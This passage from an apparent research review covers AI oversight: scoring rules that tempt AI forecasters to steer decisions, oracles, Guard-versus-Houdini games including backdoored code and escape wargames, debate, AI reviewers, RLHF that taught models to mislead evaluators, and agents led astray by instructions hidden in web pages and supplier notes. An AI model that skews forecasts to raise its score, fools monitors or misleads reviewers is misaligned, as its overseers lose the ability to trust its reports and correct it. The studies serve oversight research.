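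Making the random choice rarer reduces the chance of a bad decision but makes the rewards more erratic, because the rare scores have to be larger. It also slows learning, because an AI that learns from its scores has to experience some tests, while a calculating expert needs only the prospect of one. A town that redesigned its network every 40 years and chose at random 1% of the time would choose at random about once in 4,000 years.

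*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of something the decision maker can observe whichever option it chooses. Before choosing between two reservoir sites, for example, the town could ask the AI to forecast the results of soil tests at both. The town would then carry out both tests. The AI would have good reason to predict the results honestly, but the town would still have to work out what they meant for the reservoir.

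### Giving the AI a share of the result

Taking a point off for failure gives the AI a stake in success. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that under every proper rule in their setting, the decision maker in effect gives or sells the expert shares in the project, and each further share costs more than the last.

In the repair example, an AI that reports *r* in effect buys 2*r* shares for *r*² points, and each share pays one point if the repair succeeds. The next share always costs *r* points. An AI that believes the repair has a 60% chance of working will buy until the price reaches 0.6, so its purchase reveals its belief. Because it owns shares, it also wants the town to choose the repair most likely to succeed.

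Before the town could sell shares in a whole network, it would have to put one combined value on clean water, low bills and the neighbours' wells. Hudson notes that people often find this difficult, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what they value or whether they can report it honestly. An AI with shares would also gain from tampering with the gauges that record success.

When the decision maker consults several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that in general none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure. An AI critic that profited from failure could gain by helping a bad plan get approved. The town therefore can't simply pay a critic more when the plan it criticised goes wrong.

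The town might instead divide the work between two experts. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an expert who knows the best option recommends it and is paid in proportion to the result, while another predicts the outcome in detail and is paid for accuracy. The predictor has no reason to lie because the decision maker always follows the recommendation. But this means the town can't use the prediction to reject the plan. If it were willing to, the predictor could again influence the choice.

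### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's method rewards only accuracy but makes two predictors compete. Each earns its own score minus the other's. If the chosen option has a true chance *p*, a predictor that reports *r* against a rival that reports *s* earns on average

(*s* − *p*)² − (*r* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) cancels out. Steering the town towards a predictable option raises both predictors' accuracy scores equally, so neither gains from it.

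When the predictors disagree, the town can believe the more favourable forecast for each option. If one predictor understates A as 0.05 and the other honestly reports 0.6, the town chooses A and the first predictor loses about 0.30. If both understate A, either could gain 0.30 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that when each predictor is doing the best it can against the other, the town takes the best option and receives honest forecasts for it. He also proves that only this kind of competition can achieve that result unless the scoring treats some outcomes as better than others, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

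Forecasts for the rejected options can still be wrong. The town could improve them by choosing at random among the options it would be willing to take, so it would never have to risk a disastrous one.

The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. If one is mistaken, the other may gain by lying. Chen and Kash discuss an example from Othman and Sandholm, set in a market where each forecaster earns money by improving on the previous forecast. Option A has a 0.8 chance of success and B has 0.75, but one forecaster has wrongly put B at 0.3. A better-informed forecaster gains nothing by correcting B to 0.75, because the decision maker will still choose A and never test the correction. If it reports 0.81 instead, the decision maker chooses B and the forecaster profits from its rival's mistake. The same lie would score about 0.20 in Hudson's competition if the other predictor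 sincerely believed that B's chance was 0.3.

Using two copies of one model would make such differences less common, but neither copy would be penalized for a mistake that both made.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Training took account of how each forecast affected the choice, so it would push the networks to manipulate the choice if that raised their scores. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the chosen action, but their forecasts across all eight actions got worse and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Both the forecasts and the results kept improving when the networks competed. This also held when the two predictors made somewhat different forecasts, which is mild evidence that the method can tolerate some disagreement.

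### Forecasts that change what they describe

A forecast can also influence events when nobody is choosing between options. If the waterworks announces a likely shortage, people may fill their baths and cause one. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose the chance of a water shortage rises steadily with the AI's forecast, from 20% if it forecasts 0% to 80% if it forecasts 100%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate once people have heard it, and it gets 0.75 under the quadratic score. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both wrong, but each gets 0.80 because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Since these two get the same score, the AI is given no reason to prefer the 0% forecast, which makes a shortage less likely.

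Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the expert believes will happen. For events with two outcomes, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one, if the forecast has only limited influence. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome.

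If a forecast affects the outcome only through what the town does, the town can ask for a separate forecast for each action it might take. The AI's prediction then can't change the result of a given action, but it can still influence which action the town takes, as in the repair example. The actions also have to be specific, because a pessimistic forecast for "repairing the main" might persuade the town to buy cheaper pipe. Describing every detail creates an enormous number of options, but Hudson proves that his competition can search them by repeatedly discarding half, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million options.

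### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes another way to remove a forecast's influence. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Most of the time, the oracle writes its answer, receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the event, scores the forecast and rewards the oracle.

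The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to manipulate its readers. It does best by predicting what will happen if the answer stays hidden. In the shortage example, if publishing nothing has the same effect as forecasting no shortage, the oracle will report a 20% chance of a shortage. Publishing that figure raises the chance to 32%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this difference with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was published. As the network learned, its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

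The automatic scorer must check the answer without human help, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate the scorer. People also must not put the same question to another oracle after an answer has been hidden, because the first oracle might then predict their reaction to the second oracle's answer. Conditional predictions present a larger obstacle. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden. To score a forecast about the new network, the town would sometimes have to build the network without having read the forecast.

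*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) has the AI plan as though nobody will read its answers, so no real answers need to be hidden. The unread answers exist only in the AI's model of the world, so the quality of the forecast depends on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them.

### From ideal experts to trained models

The theorems describe an expert that works out which forecast will score best and reports it. An AI trained only to predict past events may not behave like this. Its forecasts couldn't have changed those events, so training rewarded it for accuracy, not for steering anyone's choices.

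Hudson lists several ways the problem could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. A model trained on historical data might behave differently once it detected that its forecasts influenced events. Competition might also favour manipulative models without anyone training them to manipulate. If towns bought whichever AI had the most accurate record, one that averaged 0.91 by steering them towards hopeless repairs would outsell an honest one that averaged 0.76.

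Simulations suggest that learning systems respond to these incentives only some of the time. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) trained agents to make forecasts for a decision maker who always chose the option that looked best. In most runs the agents learned to report almost honestly, but some learned to understate particular options, much as Othman and Sandholm had predicted. Hudson also retrained networks that had learned to manipulate. Their manipulation decreased when forecasts had no influence during training, which resembles training on past events, and decreased faster and further when two differing forecasts competed.

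These were small systems in artificial settings, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real data. The 2025 work on conditional forecasts is mathematical and continues the search for scoring rules that work when forecasts influence events. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, from October 2026, still lists the influence of forecasts on events among the fundamental problems with oracles. Neither shows whether a language model that advises people on real decisions would learn to understate the merits of some options so that they would reject them.

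A waterworks could test its AI's honesty on small decisions by occasionally trying a valve setting that the AI had advised against and comparing the result with the forecast. If these settings regularly did better than predicted, the operators would have reason to distrust the AI's advice. But an AI that was honest about valves might not be honest about the network, where the town can't run such a test.

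## Experiments on oversight as tasks grow harder and systems stronger

Researchers can score an overseer's judgement only on tasks where they already know the right answer. They therefore pick tasks that are hard for the overseer but not for themselves, such as questions about a text the overseer can't see, or papers in which the researchers have planted mistakes. They can then vary the strength of the AI, the help the overseer gets, or how much effort the overseer can put into each check.

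### When the system is stronger than its overseer

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied oversight as a contest between two AI models. A "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard", which tries to catch or stop it. The researchers paired models of different strengths in four games and recorded how often each Guard won.

They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

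1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%. Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model could play at all, then rise steadily with its general rating, and level off once it played perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game. In the oversight games, they mostly looked at how steeply the game ratings rose with general rating. If a gain in general ability helps Guards more than Houdinis, oversight gets easier as both improve.

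| Game | What the Guard does | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks an answer after two debaters argue | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden behaviour in a program | Helps both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
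| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Helps the monitor, hardly helps the AI | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is in general ability, and the percentages are projected from the fitted lines. Debate has by far the highest success rate at this gap, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, whereas a Guard playing at random would almost never win the other games. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

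The projections already assume that people use the best available chain of overseers. In such a chain, a weak AI that people trust oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of each step's chance of success.

A chain of overseers helps if Guards have a natural advantage. Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. If the untrusted system is 800 points stronger than the trusted one, the trusted system is 200 points behind when it oversees the other directly, and it succeeds 24% of the time. If the 800 points are split into four steps of 200, each Guard is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 68% of the time.

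Without the 600-point advantage, direct oversight would succeed 1% of the time and the four-step chain 0.3%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case, because each extra step is another chance to fail. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

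These percentages are hard to apply to real decisions. All the players were AI models, and the researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave. A 10% success rate in Backdoor Code is the chance of catching a system that is trying to hide something. It doesn't mean that nine in ten ordinary decisions by a stronger system would be bad. Many of the hidden changes were obvious to humans, so a person might have done better than the AI reviewers. Stronger Houdinis did well in that game because more of their altered programs worked, not because the changes were harder to spot.

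The researchers also played only single steps, and they assumed the steps were independent when they did their calculation for chains. But if the first Guard passes a system with a hidden fault, that system becomes the next Guard, and the fault may affect every later step.

### Overseers with an AI assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model with more knowledge than they have and researchers compare the non-experts' answers with those of experts. People who could talk to the model did better than the model alone or people without it.

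Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. They may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. (People may also have talked longer about the harder questions.)

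Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would be less useful. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually right. Its direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers every time.

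Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a clear overall improvement. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Their probability estimates were somewhat less accurate than the other group's.

In a second study, people searched online to check a model's long answers, and some also had the model's guidance on how to do this. With or without that guidance, people became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

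AI assistance can make human judgement worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when human raters saw an AI's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the cases the AI got wrong than they did unaided. Showing them two outputs with opposing verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that raters might always defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation, which would cancel the benefit of having a human rater.

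### Debates in front of human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier experiments on debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about a long text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Another 2024 study found that when an AI judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent benefit over letting the judge answer directly.

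Two newer studies test whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. Both compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of argument from AI systems that could cite reference sources. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments as their subject matter, and about half of their judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Their five experiments with people involved 507 judges in all.

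| Study and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Same study, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Same study, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Same study, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |

Debate beat consultancy in Rahman and colleagues' study partly because fewer people abandoned a correct answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, about half of the judges changed their minds. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy was too small to be conclusive.

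The improvement in Carro and colleagues' study is larger but harder to interpret. The debate group started below 50%, so its members would have improved by forgetting their beliefs and guessing. About half of the 16-point rise could have come from debate simply making people doubt their beliefs. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing would not have raised its score.

Combining votes worked better than discussion. In groups that talked after the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. More confident judgements were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements made after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A waterworks could use confidence to decide which judgements need a second opinion, but even the confident judgements were wrong about a quarter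 of the time.

### Debates in front of weaker AI judges

An organisation with too few people to judge the debates may want an AI to do it. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance, and the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

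When all the AI judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. On panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often. Deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't help panels of copies.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem, so the critic's only advantage is being better at checking.

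Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models tested, compared with letting the proposer argue alone, and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions.

A large capability gap didn't rule out success. In one of the pairings that improved, the debater could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles and the judge only 12.5%. Improvement depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general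 rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

In the same experiment, a single critique also gave nearly all the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, although the theory of debate relies on long exchanges to handle harder questions. These models had not trained against each other, and the experiment doesn't show whether rebuttals would matter with models that had.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests a different way to help weak judges. Evaluating adversarial persuasion takes a capable judge, so in its method the AI systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify.

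### How much an AI reviewer can find

A critic is useful only if it finds real faults. Several recent experiments measure this using scientific papers, which resemble a network plan more than logic puzzles do.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, so they often missed different errors. In all seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An engineer reading a network plan could likewise miss a danger left out of the plan.

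Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter because somebody has to investigate each one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both false alarms and the share of mistakes found. Researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI had flagged in 60 published papers on AI and confirmed 263, so about one alarm in six was false. In a separate test, the same AI found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted.

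For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The best-rated human reviewers' points were factually correct 92.3% of the time, 6 to 10 percentage points more often than the AI reviewers' points, but the AI reviewers raised more significant issues.

These studies measure what an AI reviewer finds but not what a person then decides. An engineer with a list of 20 alleged faults still has to work out which are real, and people often failed at a similar task in the assistant experiments.

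### Harder errors and limited time

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Nearly every AI reviewer caught more errors the more blatant they were. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied reviewing effort instead. An AI reviewer checked drafts containing figures from company accounts and could look up only a limited number of lines in those accounts.

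| Look-ups allowed | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first look-up was the most valuable because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would predict. Each later look-up added about eight or nine percentage points to the chance of catching the fault. A reviewer with nine look-ups and nine faulty drafts would catch about three by checking one line in each, but only one by checking a single draft completely. Spreading the look-ups is better if the drafts matter equally, but a complete check may be worth more for a draft that could cause a disaster.

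The experiment counted each look-up as three minutes and each undetected error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, so it would be worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though not in the way the paper's theory recommends. There were only 25 faulty drafts for each number of look-ups, and the result is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

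In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each AI answer about a long text, and ten programmers had ten minutes to judge each AI-written program.

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often.

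| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong answers approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Less effort by the reviewers doesn't explain the change. People used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

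In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for human approval, didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right even though it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

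Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. Their criticism doesn't refute the finding that people misjudged the original models' answers more often after training, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary training for approval produces such models.

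Later experiments suggest the danger is real in some settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest rating from evaluators. When advising shoppers, the model also used four kinds of misleading language more often, including unverified claims and true but deceptive statements. In a study with people, *RLHS* (2025) found that users' satisfaction with a similarly trained model dropped sharply once they saw how its advice had turned out.

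None of these experiments reports how error rates vary with the length of the item under review. Wen and colleagues kept the time limits fixed, and *Counting the Bandages* varied the number of look-ups but not the size of the drafts. The results therefore don't show whether a town's engineers would judge a thousand-page plan in a hundred hours as well as they judge a ten-page plan in one.

### Whether need rises or ability falls

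There is fairly good evidence that overseers become less able as tasks grow harder and systems stronger. They do worse against stronger opponents, miss subtle errors more often, and catch fewer errors when they can check less. Help from a critic who is better at checking than the overseer offsets some of this decline.

To show that the need for oversight rises, an experiment would have to vary how much harm an unchecked decision could do. In these studies, a wrong answer about medicine did no more harm than one about Lojban. Recchia and colleagues told some people they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning, but this had no clear effect on their accuracy. Missing a bonus is also a much smaller harm than, for example, a town losing its water supply.

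Their results still show why stakes matter. People rejected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, but also roughly 100 of its 576 right ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the town would do better to accept all the model's answers. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, human review would be worth having if accepting a wrong answer did more than about one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

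If a better model were right 95% of the time, and people rejected the same shares of its right and wrong answers as before, they would reject about nine right answers for every wrong one they caught. For the checking to be worthwhile, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A more accurate system can therefore need less checking on small decisions while still needing it on large ones. The experiments show people's ability to oversee AI falling, but they can't show whether the need for oversight rises overall, because that depends on whether the stakes grow faster than errors become rarer.

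## Experiments with predictions as an aid to oversight

The overseers in the experiments so far judged finished work, such as an answer, a program or a paper. If an AI can forecast an action's results, people can judge the action before the AI takes it. Researchers have tried this with imagined video clips, written forecasts of what a computer-using agent's next actions will cause, and risk scores that show people where to look.

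### Rating behaviour that hasn't happened

Reinforcement learning usually teaches an agent to avoid a danger by letting it run into that danger many times. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method that teaches the agent about dangers in a learned simulation instead.

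The system learns from recordings of an agent moving at random to predict what each action leads to. It uses this predictor to make up short episodes of behaviour. A user labels each step of an episode as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The system repeats this process with new episodes until the user is satisfied with the networks' ratings. The finished agent acts for real only after this, choosing the actions whose predicted results the networks rate highest.

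The user's time is limited, so ReQueST looks for four kinds of episode: those the networks disagree about, those they rate very highly, those they rate very badly, and those unlike anything the user has labelled. The highly rated episodes help to expose reward hacking, because if the networks have wrongly learned to rate some behaviour highly, the user can correct them before any agent exploits the mistake. At the waterworks, every gauge in such an episode might read three bar while the streets between them run dry. If the episode showed the streets, an operator would label it unsafe.

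An episode can be informative but impossible. ReQueST therefore picks the episode *τ* with the highest value of

*J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*),

where *J* measures how useful a label would be, *p* is how probable the episode is according to the predictor, and *λ* sets how much realism counts. If *λ* is zero, the user may get episodes that make no sense. If it is very large, the user sees only ordinary behaviour, and the labels teach the networks little.

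In a simple navigation task, the networks learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the finished agent never entered one. Agents produced by earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But the tests used programs that already knew the correct labels in place of human users, so the results don't show whether people could label the states correctly.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the method with people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. They paid 20 contractors to explore the arena carefully for a total of 160 hours, instead of letting an agent wander at random, and trained the predictor on the recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the predictor and drawing a curve under each one to rate every moment from −1 to 1.

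Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of those falls were the contractors' mistakes while exploring. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. It did learn to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

In another version, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task, although they sometimes touched the blocks in small arenas.

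People spent 16 hours making recordings for every hour spent rating clips. More rating wouldn't have helped much, since the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 rated clips. The kind of rating mattered more than the number. When contractors only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an agent eating one. Even with the richer ratings, the researchers had to program an extra reward for eating, or the agent would have stood beside an apple without touching it.

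Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method needs enough safe recordings, and that some tasks are too difficult for most people to demonstrate safely. The method also works best when danger approaches gradually. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe in an instant, so there are few near misses for people to rate. Above all, people have to recognise an unsafe state, and a future AI might tamper with something in a way they can't recognise. A waterworks could meet these conditions for valve movements, which its operators can demonstrate every day, but not for a redesign of the whole network.

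### Automatic checks on predicted effects

Several recent systems check agents that operate computers by using language models to forecast, in words, the effects of an action. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades the computer's main copy of the Python programming language to get a program running. The upgrade fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. A check based only on the current screen would probably allow the upgrade.

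Before an agent takes each action, SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the task, the most recent steps and a list of written safety rules. The model predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the task in the longer term, then reports any rules the action would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

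Chen and colleagues tested this on two sets of tasks. OS-Harm includes attacks by outsiders and tasks in which the agent may cause harm through its own poor decisions. WASP consists of attacks in which someone has hidden malicious instructions in a web page.

| | No check | SafePred |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, tasks that followed the rules | 87.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm, tasks completed | 22.0% | 35.0% |
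| WASP, tasks that followed the rules | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| WASP, tasks completed | 63.1% | 97.6% |

The agent took about three times as long with SafePred and processed nearly twice as much text. In a separate test on recorded WASP runs, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. At that rate, an agent taking 20 safe steps would trigger about one false alarm.

These results are good, but they provide little evidence of long-range foresight. The WASP attacks all cause immediate harm, and an older check without forecasts had already raised rule-following on WASP to 92.9%. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved delayed harm. The unchecked agent broke a rule in three of them, and the agent with SafePred broke none. An agent that received only a general safety warning also broke none, but it completed just one of the 44 tasks. Another language model judged whether the agents had followed the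 rules, which adds some uncertainty to all these figures.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of forecast with four newer models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. They compared agents without forecasts, agents that could request a forecast, and agents that could act only if the forecast was acceptable.

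| Agent's model | Office work, safety score: none / optional / enforced | Household tasks completed safely: none / optional / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

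Enforced forecasts made all four agents safer at office work but only one safer at household tasks. The models also had to process about six times as much text for office work and three times as much for household tasks. The largest apparent gains in safety sometimes came with a drop in useful work. GLM's score for completing office tasks, for example, fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

Optional forecasts did little to make agents' actions safer. Agents asked for one in between 25% and 47% of the office tasks, and although they usually changed their action afterwards, the change made it safer in at most a fifth of the cases Zhao and colleagues counted. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) similarly reports that many agents were reluctant to run a simulation even when it would have helped, and that more capable models were more reluctant. When agents did run one,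 they sometimes considered only a single possible future or trusted their own overconfident reasoning over the result.

Zhao and colleagues then changed what the enforced forecasts contained, to find out whether the agent was using the information. They report these scores for Qwen3.5-27B on office work:

| What the agent received | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
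| Ordinary forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in place of the forecast | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast with its meaning reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Nonsense forecasts made the agent at least as safe as real ones did. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from interrupting the agent, since an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. Real forecasts were still useful because they allowed the agent to do more harmless work.

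The last row is the most informative for oversight. Trying an action in a copy of the system shows exactly what happens next, yet this made the agent no safer than an ordinary forecast did. Harm can still arise several steps later from actions that each looked acceptable. In one recorded run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead without checking anything else.

The extra time is less of a problem when the forecast is only a number. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a small predictor that estimates risk in an average of 0.025 seconds, about 250 times faster than one check that reasons in words. A system can use this score to stop an action, but a person can't tell from it what outcome to expect, and so can't judge whether that outcome would be acceptable.

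### People approving actions and plans

People who approve an agent's actions often can't tell what they are agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users and found that uninformative approval requests played a part in 31. The requests showed commands instead of what those commands would do to the user's files. One was for permission to run a routine-looking setup script, which could have contained any code. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through automatically, and some users had chosen this to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

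In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating an action's consequence helps oversight. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

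Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays. The fullest display added a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", but left the volunteer to decide whether this broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
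| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

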